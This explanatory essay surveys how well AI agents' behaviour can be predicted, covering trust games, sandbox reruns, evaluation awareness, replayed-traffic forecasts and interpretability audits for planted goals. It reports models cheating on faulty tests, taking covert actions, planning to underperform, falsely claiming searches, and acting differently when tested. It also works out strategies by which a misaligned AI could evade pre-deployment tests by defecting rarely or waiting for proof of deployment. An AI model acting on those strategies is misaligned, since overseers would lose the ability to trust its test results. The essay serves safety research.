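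Alice's problem in this game is that she will accept bad odds once she has paid to learn them. A more precise estimate of c wouldn't help her, because she already learns c exactly. If she could commit in advance to testing every robot and rejecting any that cooperates less than 95% of the time, Bob would send one that cooperates exactly 95% of the time. He would average $24,000, and she would average $12,000 after paying for the test. Many customners might refuse bad odds in this way without any formal commitment. A bank that openly stole from one depositor in six would have trouble finding depositors, even if its interest rates made up for the risk.

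Bob could also solve the problem by giving up his private randomness. If he fixed the seed before the test and let Alice use it, the game would again have the equilibrium that earns him $20,000, provided that Alice could see that he was no longer able to surprise her.

Kovařík and colleagues extend the negative result to every game in which the robot sees Alice's move before it acts and never picks a response when another would be better for both players. In such games, a test that reveals only probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both. The robot can treat Alice so badly after every other move that she makes the move Bob wants, even if it gives her no more than she could have secured without him. She then has nothing to gain from a test.

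### Partial trust

The collapse depends on Alice having only two options, trusting Bob completely or leaving. In an extended version of the game, she can also trust him partially, for example by registering her business where taxes are higher and banks are safer. With partial trust, Alice and Bob each get $10,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000. The robot can't tell whether she has chosen full or partial trust.

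A robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time is no longer Bob's best choice. Alice would respond to it with partial trust, which would give her about $4,200 on average and Bob $12,500. To get full trust, he has to make it at least as good for her as partial trust:

20c − 100(1 − c) ≥ 10c − 25(1 − c).

This requires c to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. A robot at that level is worth about $5,900 to Alice and, if she trusts it fully, $29,400 to Bob.

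The game now has an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes tests. The test still costs $2,000. Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice tests about 31% of the time. When she does, she fully trusts the first kind of robot and walks out on the second. Otherwise she trusts partially. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

Both do better than if they walked away, but Alice gets only about a fifth of what an exact prediction would give her. Bob's privacy leaves him worse off too. Walking out remains an equilibrium, as in the simpler game, because a test that reveals only probabilities never removes an equilibrium that existed without it.

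The general result covers games with several levels of trust if Bob gains enough from full trust when he cooperates and some lower level offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk. Kovařík and colleagues also find that these tests can help when two players must choose the same project before they can trust each other in it. As with exact tests, there is probably no fast general way to tell which games these tests improve.

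In this equilibrium, Bob has to set his robot's honesty to within a fraction of a percentage point. A few lines of code could do this by drawing a random number and stealing if it is above 0.882, but Alice could easily find those lines. Training a language model to steal in 11.8% of cases, and checking that it did, would be much harder. Alice would need about 1,000 runs to measure an honesty rate near 88% to within 2 percentage points. An agent whose developer simply tried to make it honest might therefore be easier to trust than the theory suggests, because the developer can't tune it finely enough to exploit Alice.

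### When unpredictability protects the agent

Bob's private randomness hurts him because he wants Alice to trust him, but in other games an agent needs it. Bell and colleagues use the old puzzle Death in Damascus. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and a man in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo. He survives only if he and Death end up in different cities, and Death can predict his policy. In their version, survival is worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man does.

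If the man goes to Damascus with probability p, his average payoff is 20p(1 − p). Any fixed choice gives him zero. Tossing a fair coin gives him an average of 5, the best he can do. This works only because Death knows the probabilities but not how the coin will land. If Death had the random seed that determines the toss, the man would die whatever policy he chose.

Passwords work the same way. In the startup example, two partners could do business until one became able to simulate the other's choice of password. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the partners can still do business if the simulation reveals only probabilities, because the second partner can pick a password at random and the first learns only that all passwords are equally likely. They also prove that in some games, this kind of simulation makes better outcomes possible for both players and an exact simulation does not.

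An AI agent may need to be both predictable and unpredictable in the same transaction. For example, a purchasing agent has to convince a supplier that it will keep the supplier's costs confidential, but it also has to keep its payment account password secret. Its owner could publish the random seed that governs the negotiation and generate the password on a separate device that no copy of the agent includes.

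## Does a copy in a sandbox behave like the deployed system?

A supplier that has an exact copy of a purchasing agent and knows its random seed still has to give the copy the same input the real agent will get. By the middle of a negotiation, that input includes the system prompt, the agent's notes on earlier deals, the result of every database query it has made, the supplier's own messages, and any messages from other agents in the buyer's company. The supplier knows only its own messages and has to guess or imitate the rest.

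### What a faithful rerun must reproduce

Even a single request can be hard to rerun. HackerNoon's *The Missing Layer in AI Reliability* describes a user who sent in a screenshot of a strange answer from an AI service. When the engineers sent the same prompt to the same model with the same settings, they got a completely different answer. Random sampling may explain this, but the provider may also have updated the model, changed the template around the user's words, or passed the request to another company's servers. The article recommends recording the final prompt text, the template version, and both the model requested and the model that answered.

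An agent with tools also depends on the systems those tools reach. Suppose the agent checks the factory's stock during the real negotiation and finds 12 parts left, while the sandbox database shows 4,000. The copy then has much less reason to accept a high price. A tester can record the real tools' responses and replay them, but this works only while the copy sends the same queries. If it sends a new one, the tester has to make up a response or query the live system, and some requests, such as a payment, can't be sent to the live system twice.

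People and other agents are even harder to simulate, because they react to what the agent writes. If the copy makes a factory owner an unusual offer, the tester needs to know how the owner would have responded.

These mismatches add up over a long task. Suppose each step of the rerun matches reality 99% of the time, and any mismatch sends the copy down a different path. The copy then stays on the real path for all of a 10-step task 90% of the time, but for all of a 200-step task only 13% of the time. A yes-or-no forecast can still be right after the copy diverges, since many paths lead to the same decision. But an early difference can also change the decision, for instance if it determines whether the agent opens the file with the supplier's confidential costs.

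A tester can prevent the drift by restarting the copy from the real, recorded state before each step. This makes the forecast much more reliable but limits it to the next action. That is enough for an owner who wants to approve each payment before it goes out. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem needs a longer forecast, because he must predict before the ride whether the man will pay on arrival. He could record the man's state on arrival only after giving him the ride.

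### How surroundings change behaviour

A wrong stock figure gives the agent a different problem to solve, so a different answer would be unsurprising. An agent's surroundings can also change whether it follows its rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. The honest options were to submit correct code anyway or to report the fault.

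One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of these agents, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Running the agent alone 10,000 times would have given a very precise estimate of its honesty when alone, but would not have helped predict its honesty in a team.

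Details that a tester might easily leave out had large effects. Telling agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the number who cheated from 4 to 30 out of 68. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat and the cheats were marked as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

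The agents' memory also affected how often they cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect therefore came from the conversation itself, and a tester who copied only the weights and notes would have missed it.

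Models differ widely in how much their teammates influence them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier study found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models are most easily influenced may depend on the setting. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that teammates can greatly change an agent's behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary offices. A supplier worried about its confidential costs would want to know what the purchasing agent's colleagues do with such information.

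Changes that look trivial may matter too. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents 544 elementary questions that test whether models get easy things right every time, including when a question varies slightly. Google reports that leading models made significant progress on them in the six months before the November 2026 launch, but it is still collecting everyday questions that current models get wrong.

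Answering correctly every time is much harder than answering correctly once. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. One correct answer in the sandbox is weak evidence of how the deployed system will answer a slightly different question in the real negotiation, and a predictor would do better to test twenty wordings once each than one wording twenty times.

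### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Better engineering can reduce most differences between a sandbox and the real world, but the sandbox will always be a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it.

In Alice's deal with Bobble, suppose that an AI with instructions to steal recognises the sandbox with probability a and behaves well whenever it does. An honest AI always passes. If Alice tests every time, Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages $150,000 × a by defecting, so cooperating earns Bobble more only if a is below one sixth. Above that level, the test gives Alice no grounds for trusting Bobble, and Bobble loses her as a customer even if it would have been honest.

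The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read the model's written reasoning, but the grader needs a careful rule for what counts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separates the thought that a question looks like an exam item from the thought that somebody is evaluating the model. A student's homework question may look like an exam item too, and a model that notices this hasn't concluded that it is in a sandbox.

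Another method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each one to a model, asked up to five questions chosen to bring out that model's ability to tell the two apart, and scored the transcript by how many answers pointed to a test. The model's overall result is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1.

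The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. Claude Opus 4.6, which several generations of models have since overtaken, had the highest score overall. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of transcripts could change the ranking.

This result concerns a model's ability to spot a test when asked. A model with that ability may never consider the question while it is working. Li and colleagues leave out the tendency to consider it unprompted because methods for measuring that are still immature. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle it, since the model may notice a test without mentioning it there.

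Researchers therefore also look at activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by their activations in all six models it covered. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues applied it to 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 translations mentioned one.

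| Who measured it | What counted as awareness | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, six models | Written reasoning mentions a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Translated activations mention a test, on SWE-bench Verified | 26% | Under 1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Translated activations mention a test, on a test of destructive coding | 16% | Under 1% |

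The OpenAI figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), and the Anthropic figures come from that company's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of coding problems. In Anthropic's rows, real use means conversations on claude.ai. The model never wrote that it suspected anything in the destructive-coding test.

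Anthropic's percentages are better for comparisons than as absolute rates, because checking 500 tokens instead of 50 would presumably give higher ones. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Treating that 4% as noise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found awareness above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its reasoning. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the tool detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

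According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether one of Anthropic's models was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Recognising a test without acting on it

A model may or may not behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a biology test whose documentation stated that a high score would prevent its deployment. It first planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. It behaved well because it had recognised the test, so the evaluators learned little from the result about what it would have done otherwise.

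To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to change only that awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025 with models they had trained not to act covertly. The training had cut covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases for o3. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that growing awareness may explain part of the improvement.

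In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a similar result from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's activations that represented fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

OpenAI found in November 2026 that a safety test made models look worse than they are, whereas the findings above suggest that sandboxes make them look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six models respected warnings in the test and in similar situations during real coding work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

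The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. The model succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that suspects such instructions has a reason to ignore a warning, since the warning might be one of them. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this experimentally, telling the model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

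The test cases only roughly matched the real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result makes it hard to correct for evaluation awareness with a simple rule such as "expect worse in reality", because a model's behavior in a test can be better or worse than it would be in deployment, depending on what the model infers the tester wants.

A biased test can still be useful for comparing agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so a company could use such a test to help choose between two purchasing agents. Alice needs more than a ranking because she has to know whether Bobble's AI is reliable enough to trust with her savings, and an error of 37 points could easily put its score on the wrong side of her threshold.

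A system doesn't need to understand anything to behave differently in tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and temporarily pollute less. A researcher evolving digital organisms tried to weed out the fast reproducers by checking their rates at certain moments. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly at those moments and fast the rest of the time. Training that rewards an AI for good behaviour in tests could have the same effect, whether or not the AI reasons about being tested.

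### A testing game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to show what passing tests proves about an agent that might adapt to them. In each task, a coding assistant can comply, by writing secure code, or defect, by writing code with a security hole. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, only if it sees no defection, deploys it and uses it 10,000 times. At the start, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to defect once deployed.

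If a misaligned AI defected in 1% of all tasks, its chance of passing would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the company could be almost certain that an AI that passed was aligned.

A misaligned AI that chooses its defection rate p with the tests in mind does much better. Suppose it can't tell tests from deployment and remembers nothing between tasks, so it has to use the same p everywhere. It gets 1 for each defection in deployment and 0 for each time it complies there, and it gets nothing if the company doesn't deploy it. Its average payoff is

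(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

If p is the probability that the AI defects on a given task, a higher p means more defections after deployment but a smaller chance of being deployed. The payoff is highest when 1 − p = 1,000p, so p = 1/1,001. The AI then defects about once in 1,000 tasks and has a 37% chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it writes about ten security holes in its 10,000 uses.

If the AI passes, the company's estimate of the probability that it is misaligned now falls only from 50% to 27%. An honest AI that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks would also pass 37% of the time, so the tests don't distinguish honest mistakes from strategic defection. They do still restrain a misaligned AI, which would like to defect 10,000 times but complies in 99.9% of its real work because any of those tasks might have been a test.

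Running more tests makes the AI defect less often but doesn't catch it more often. With 10,000 tests, it would defect once in 10,000 tasks and still have a 37% chance of passing them all. The table shows how the result changes with the value the AI places on an honest use, when a defection is worth 1.

| Value of an honest use | Share of tasks with a defection | Chance of passing | Security holes if deployed |
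|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

An AI that values honest work even a thousandth as much as a defection never defects, because it would lose too much by failing the tests. An AI that slightly dislikes honest work takes more risks, and the company almost always catches it.

All of this depends on the AI being unable to recognise a test. If a misaligned AI always can, it complies in every test and defects in every real task. It is then as certain to pass as an aligned AI, so passing gives the company no evidence about how it will behave in deployment, and the company's estimate stays at 50% however many tests it runs.

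### When more tests stop helping

Real agents probably fall in between, with an occasional clue about where they are. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that usually sees nothing informative but sometimes finds a "smoking gun" that could appear only in a test or only in deployment. For a purchasing agent, proof of deployment might be a payment confirmation with the bank's digital signature, which a tester can't forge. The misaligned AI complies when it finds proof of a test and defects when it finds proof of deployment, but it has a harder decision when it finds neither.

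Suppose an AI faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. Proof of deployment appears in 1% of the real tasks and in none of the tests, and the AI gains nothing from completing a task honestly. If it complies whenever it sees no proof, it passes every test and then defects in about 100 real tasks. Defecting without proof would add a few defections but risk losing those 100, so waiting for proof is clearly better. In general, if there are N tests and a share Q of real tasks contains proof, waiting is the best policy when Q is above 1/(N + 1).

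At 1%, that point comes at 99 tests. Before that, each additional test makes the AI more cautious. After that, no number of further tests would catch the AI or prevent any of the 100 defections. The only remedy is to make the proof rarer, for example by hiding the bank's signed confirmations from the agent.

Proof that the AI is in a test does less harm to the tester. Suppose that 90% of tests are obviously artificial, while the other 10% look exactly like real tasks and nothing in deployment shows that it is real. The AI complies in the obvious tests, so only about 100 of the 1,000 tests can expose it. It defects in about 1% of the tasks that look real, has a 37% chance of passing, and writes about 100 security holes after deployment instead of ten. More tests help, but the company must run ten to get the benefit of one. If almost every test is obvious, the AI defects whenever it sees no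 sign of a test.

The game assumes that the company recognises every defection. If the AI can write a security hole that looks like an honest mistake or goes unnoticed, it can do so in both tests and deployment, and realistic tests won't stop it. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the model that enough tests could make the harm arbitrarily small.

No experiment has shown a real model using the calculated rates in these tables, and current models may not be able to deliberately maintain a defection rate of one in 1,000. The conclusion about clues depends least on such precision, because a deceptive agent that only waits for an unmistakable sign of deployment doesn't have to calculate anything.

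### Forecasts from replayed traffic

The best way to stop an agent from noticing a test is to use real situations as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. To forecast the new model's behaviour after release, they used a grading program to count how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they checked the forecasts by running the same program on the new model's real conversations.

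The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only some of the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked. For those kinds, when the frequency changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Across all the kinds tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

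That correlation makes the method look better than it is, because the rates of different misbehaviours vary so much that any sensible forecast would get the common and rare ones roughly right. A harder test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that the rates won't change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, beating the forecast in 8 of them.

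The forecast was least accurate for a behaviour called calculator hacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.1, used its web browser as a calculator and told users that it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

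They then looked for the source of their errors by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. The model and the users' messages were the same as in deployment, so any difference from the real figures had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, especially through tools that didn't behave as they do in real use. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The change in what users asked for mattered much less.

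Replaying real conversations also made the tests much harder to recognise. When researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it correctly identified the standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real traffic. Agents with many tools are harder to simulate, because the simulation has to invent the tools' answers. OpenAI warns that a model may detect inconsistencies in those answers even when the rest of the conversation is real, Infobae reports.

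Outsiders can do some of this. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, had five of its models rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in its own private traffic. Forecasts from the public data were weaker but still informative. Anyone who can send requests to a model could make such forecasts without its weights. A supplier would still lack records of the purchasing agent's earlier negotiations, which belong to the company that runs the agent.

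Replay has two limits when the stakes are high. It can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). It also covers only the kinds of situation that have already occurred. An agent that has handled a million small orders honestly may never have been able to gain much by cheating, so its records can't show what it would do in its first negotiation over a whole factory.

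### Realistic tests and agents that are never sure

For situations without a record, testers have to write a convincing scenario, which can be surprisingly easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made in the laboratory. Measured awareness of being tested was the same or lower in all eleven, though some of the differences were too small to mean much. Ivanov reports building tests of scheming, called LURE, that were indistinguishable from production data.

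Such successes may not last, because OpenAI finds that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool answers and obstacles that seem too convenient. They may therefore recognize test environments that earlier models took for real. Testers can also use the better models to write better scenarios, and Kovařík and colleagues regard it as an open question whether testers or the models being tested gain more as models improve.

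Another approach, suggested by the testing game, is to make deployment look more like a test. The tester needs the agent to be unable to tell the two apart, whether it believes both are real or suspects both are tests. Ivanov therefore calls suspicion during real use an acceptable by-product of good tests.

A developer could encourage such suspicion by continuing to run tests after deployment. Suppose an agent thinks that a task is a test with probability s. Defecting brings it a gain of g if the task is real and a loss of L if it is a test. It does better to comply if

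sL > (1 − s)g.

If one task in twenty is a test and an agent can't tell which, the risk of being caught deters it from misbehaving only if the loss from being caught is more than 19 times the gain from getting away with it. The loss could easily be that large for an agent that would lose all its future work.

The restraint works only on an agent that expects to lose something by misbehaving in a test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that is never sure whether it is in a simulation will sometimes mistake the real world for one, and it may then delete a company's live database.

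## What do weights and activations reveal about what a model will do?

A sandbox shows only how a model behaves in situations the tester thinks of, and the model may detect that it is being tested. A predictor with white-box access can also look at the numbers inside the model. Interpretability research tries to make sense of these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Developers specify a model's learning process without specifying what it learns.

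### Why reading the weights isn't enough

If a programmer writes a purchasing program that rejects prices above $70, anyone who reads the code can find the line that sets the limit. A language model that behaves the same way has no such line. Training adjusted its billions of weights by tiny amounts, in whichever direction improved the output, and nothing in that process gives each weight a separate function.

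A small example shows how a network can spread concepts over several numbers. Suppose a layer has two activations in which to record three concepts. Training could give each concept a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

- price: (1, 0)
- deadline: (−0.5, 0.87)
- secrecy: (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure a concept, an investigator multiplies the two activations by the two numbers of its direction and adds the results. A text about price alone produces the activations (1, 0), which give a total of 1 for price and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. A text about a secret deadline produces (−1, 0), the sum of the deadline and secrecy directions, which gives −1 for price and 0.5 for each of the others. The investigator can therefore identify the right concepts by using the directions, but not by reading either activation alone. The first activation is −0.5 both for a text about deadlines and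 for a text about secrecy. This method fails when too many concepts occur together, since a text about all three produces (0, 0), the same activations as a text about none of them.

Many researchers think real networks do this with thousands of activations and far more concepts than activations. Investigators don't start with a list of the directions.

The same weights also produce different computations for different inputs. In a language model, a component called an attention head calculates how much each token should draw on each earlier token, and the result depends on the text. The model may process an offer of $90 very differently from an invoice. Most interpretability tools therefore work on activations, which exist only once the model has processed some input. Their users have to choose inputs, just as testers do, and a backdoor triggered by one phrase may be undetectable in the activations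 for any text without it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is the simplest tool. The investigator collects texts with a known property, such as requests that the model refused and requests that it granted, and records the activations x at one layer for each. A standard fitting procedure then finds numbers w and b that make

probability of refusal = σ(w·x + b)

as accurate as possible, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The investigator checks the probe on texts that the fitting procedure never saw. Using a probe takes almost no computing. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works.

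A probe can be accurate without showing how the model decides. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal. An accurate probe shows that the activations at that layer carry information about refusal, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the activations along the probe's direction, and checking whether the model refuses more often. If it does, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will hold for prompts that try to trick the model in a new way.

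A probe also finds only what the investigator thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for concepts without labels. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of directions d from a long learned list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

There are more directions than activations, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one input. The directions are called features. A person or another model labels a feature by reading the texts on which its f value is highest. A good label should predict which new texts will activate the feature.

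That check is weaker than it looks because such labels can score well even on random structure, as Joshi and colleagues note. The features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. If an autoencoder has no feature for "intends to overcharge", its output doesn't show that one is missing.

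### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's response to a single prompt. The method uses gradients to estimate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the final token.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate a case of false reporting. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had apparently solved the problem before calling the tool, and then relied on its own answer.

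Researchers can check such an account by suppressing the features it includes and seeing whether the output changes. But the account covers only one answer to one prompt, and a different sum could need a different graph. The graph also leaves out any feature missing from the list used to build it.

### Descriptions in words

Two newer tools use a language model to read activations. The first, an activation oracle, is usually a copy of the model under study, with extra training to answer questions about activations. The investigator inserts activations from the original model into the oracle's input, types a question and gets an answer in words. According to Anthropic's post on the method, the training questions cover the instructions the original model was following, simple properties of its text such as whether the tone is positive, and the words just before or after the point the activation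 came from.

The researchers tested the oracles by asking about secrets they had planted in models. One model had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers gave the oracle activations from the marker that opens the model's turn and asked, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four similar tasks, but ordinary prompting worked better on the fourth. The oracles had been trained only on the original model, before it learned the secrets.

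An oracle's answer may reflect its own reasoning more than that of the model it describes. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion from the same facts and report it as the model's. At worst, it may make up a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question moved the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

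Natural language autoencoders, the tool behind Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness, don't need a question. One model receives a single activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, measured by

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vector) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector).

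A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The models start from summaries that Claude wrote, which gives them a score of 0.3 or 0.4, and reach 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The descriptions therefore still fail to capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The rebuilding score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

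Some of the descriptions are nevertheless false. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers found a substantial rate of false claims, which more training didn't reduce. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. But these checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it, and there is no equivalent reference for checking claims about what the model intends.

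One way around this is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then completed the rhyme to fit the mouse theme about half the time.

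In another test, the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, this result suggests that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer.

Computation limits how much of a model's work an investigator can read in this way. Each activation needs a description hundreds of tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A long negotiation with many tool calls could exceed that, and the investigator might skip the tokens where the agent decided to break a promise.

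### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers don't know every hidden goal in a real model, so they test these tools by planting goals in models and asking investigators who don't know the answer to look for them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, promoting itself or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

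The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Needs activations? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Helper that writes many texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
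| Helper that gets the target to write users' messages | No | 53.2% |
| Helper that writes openings for the target's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

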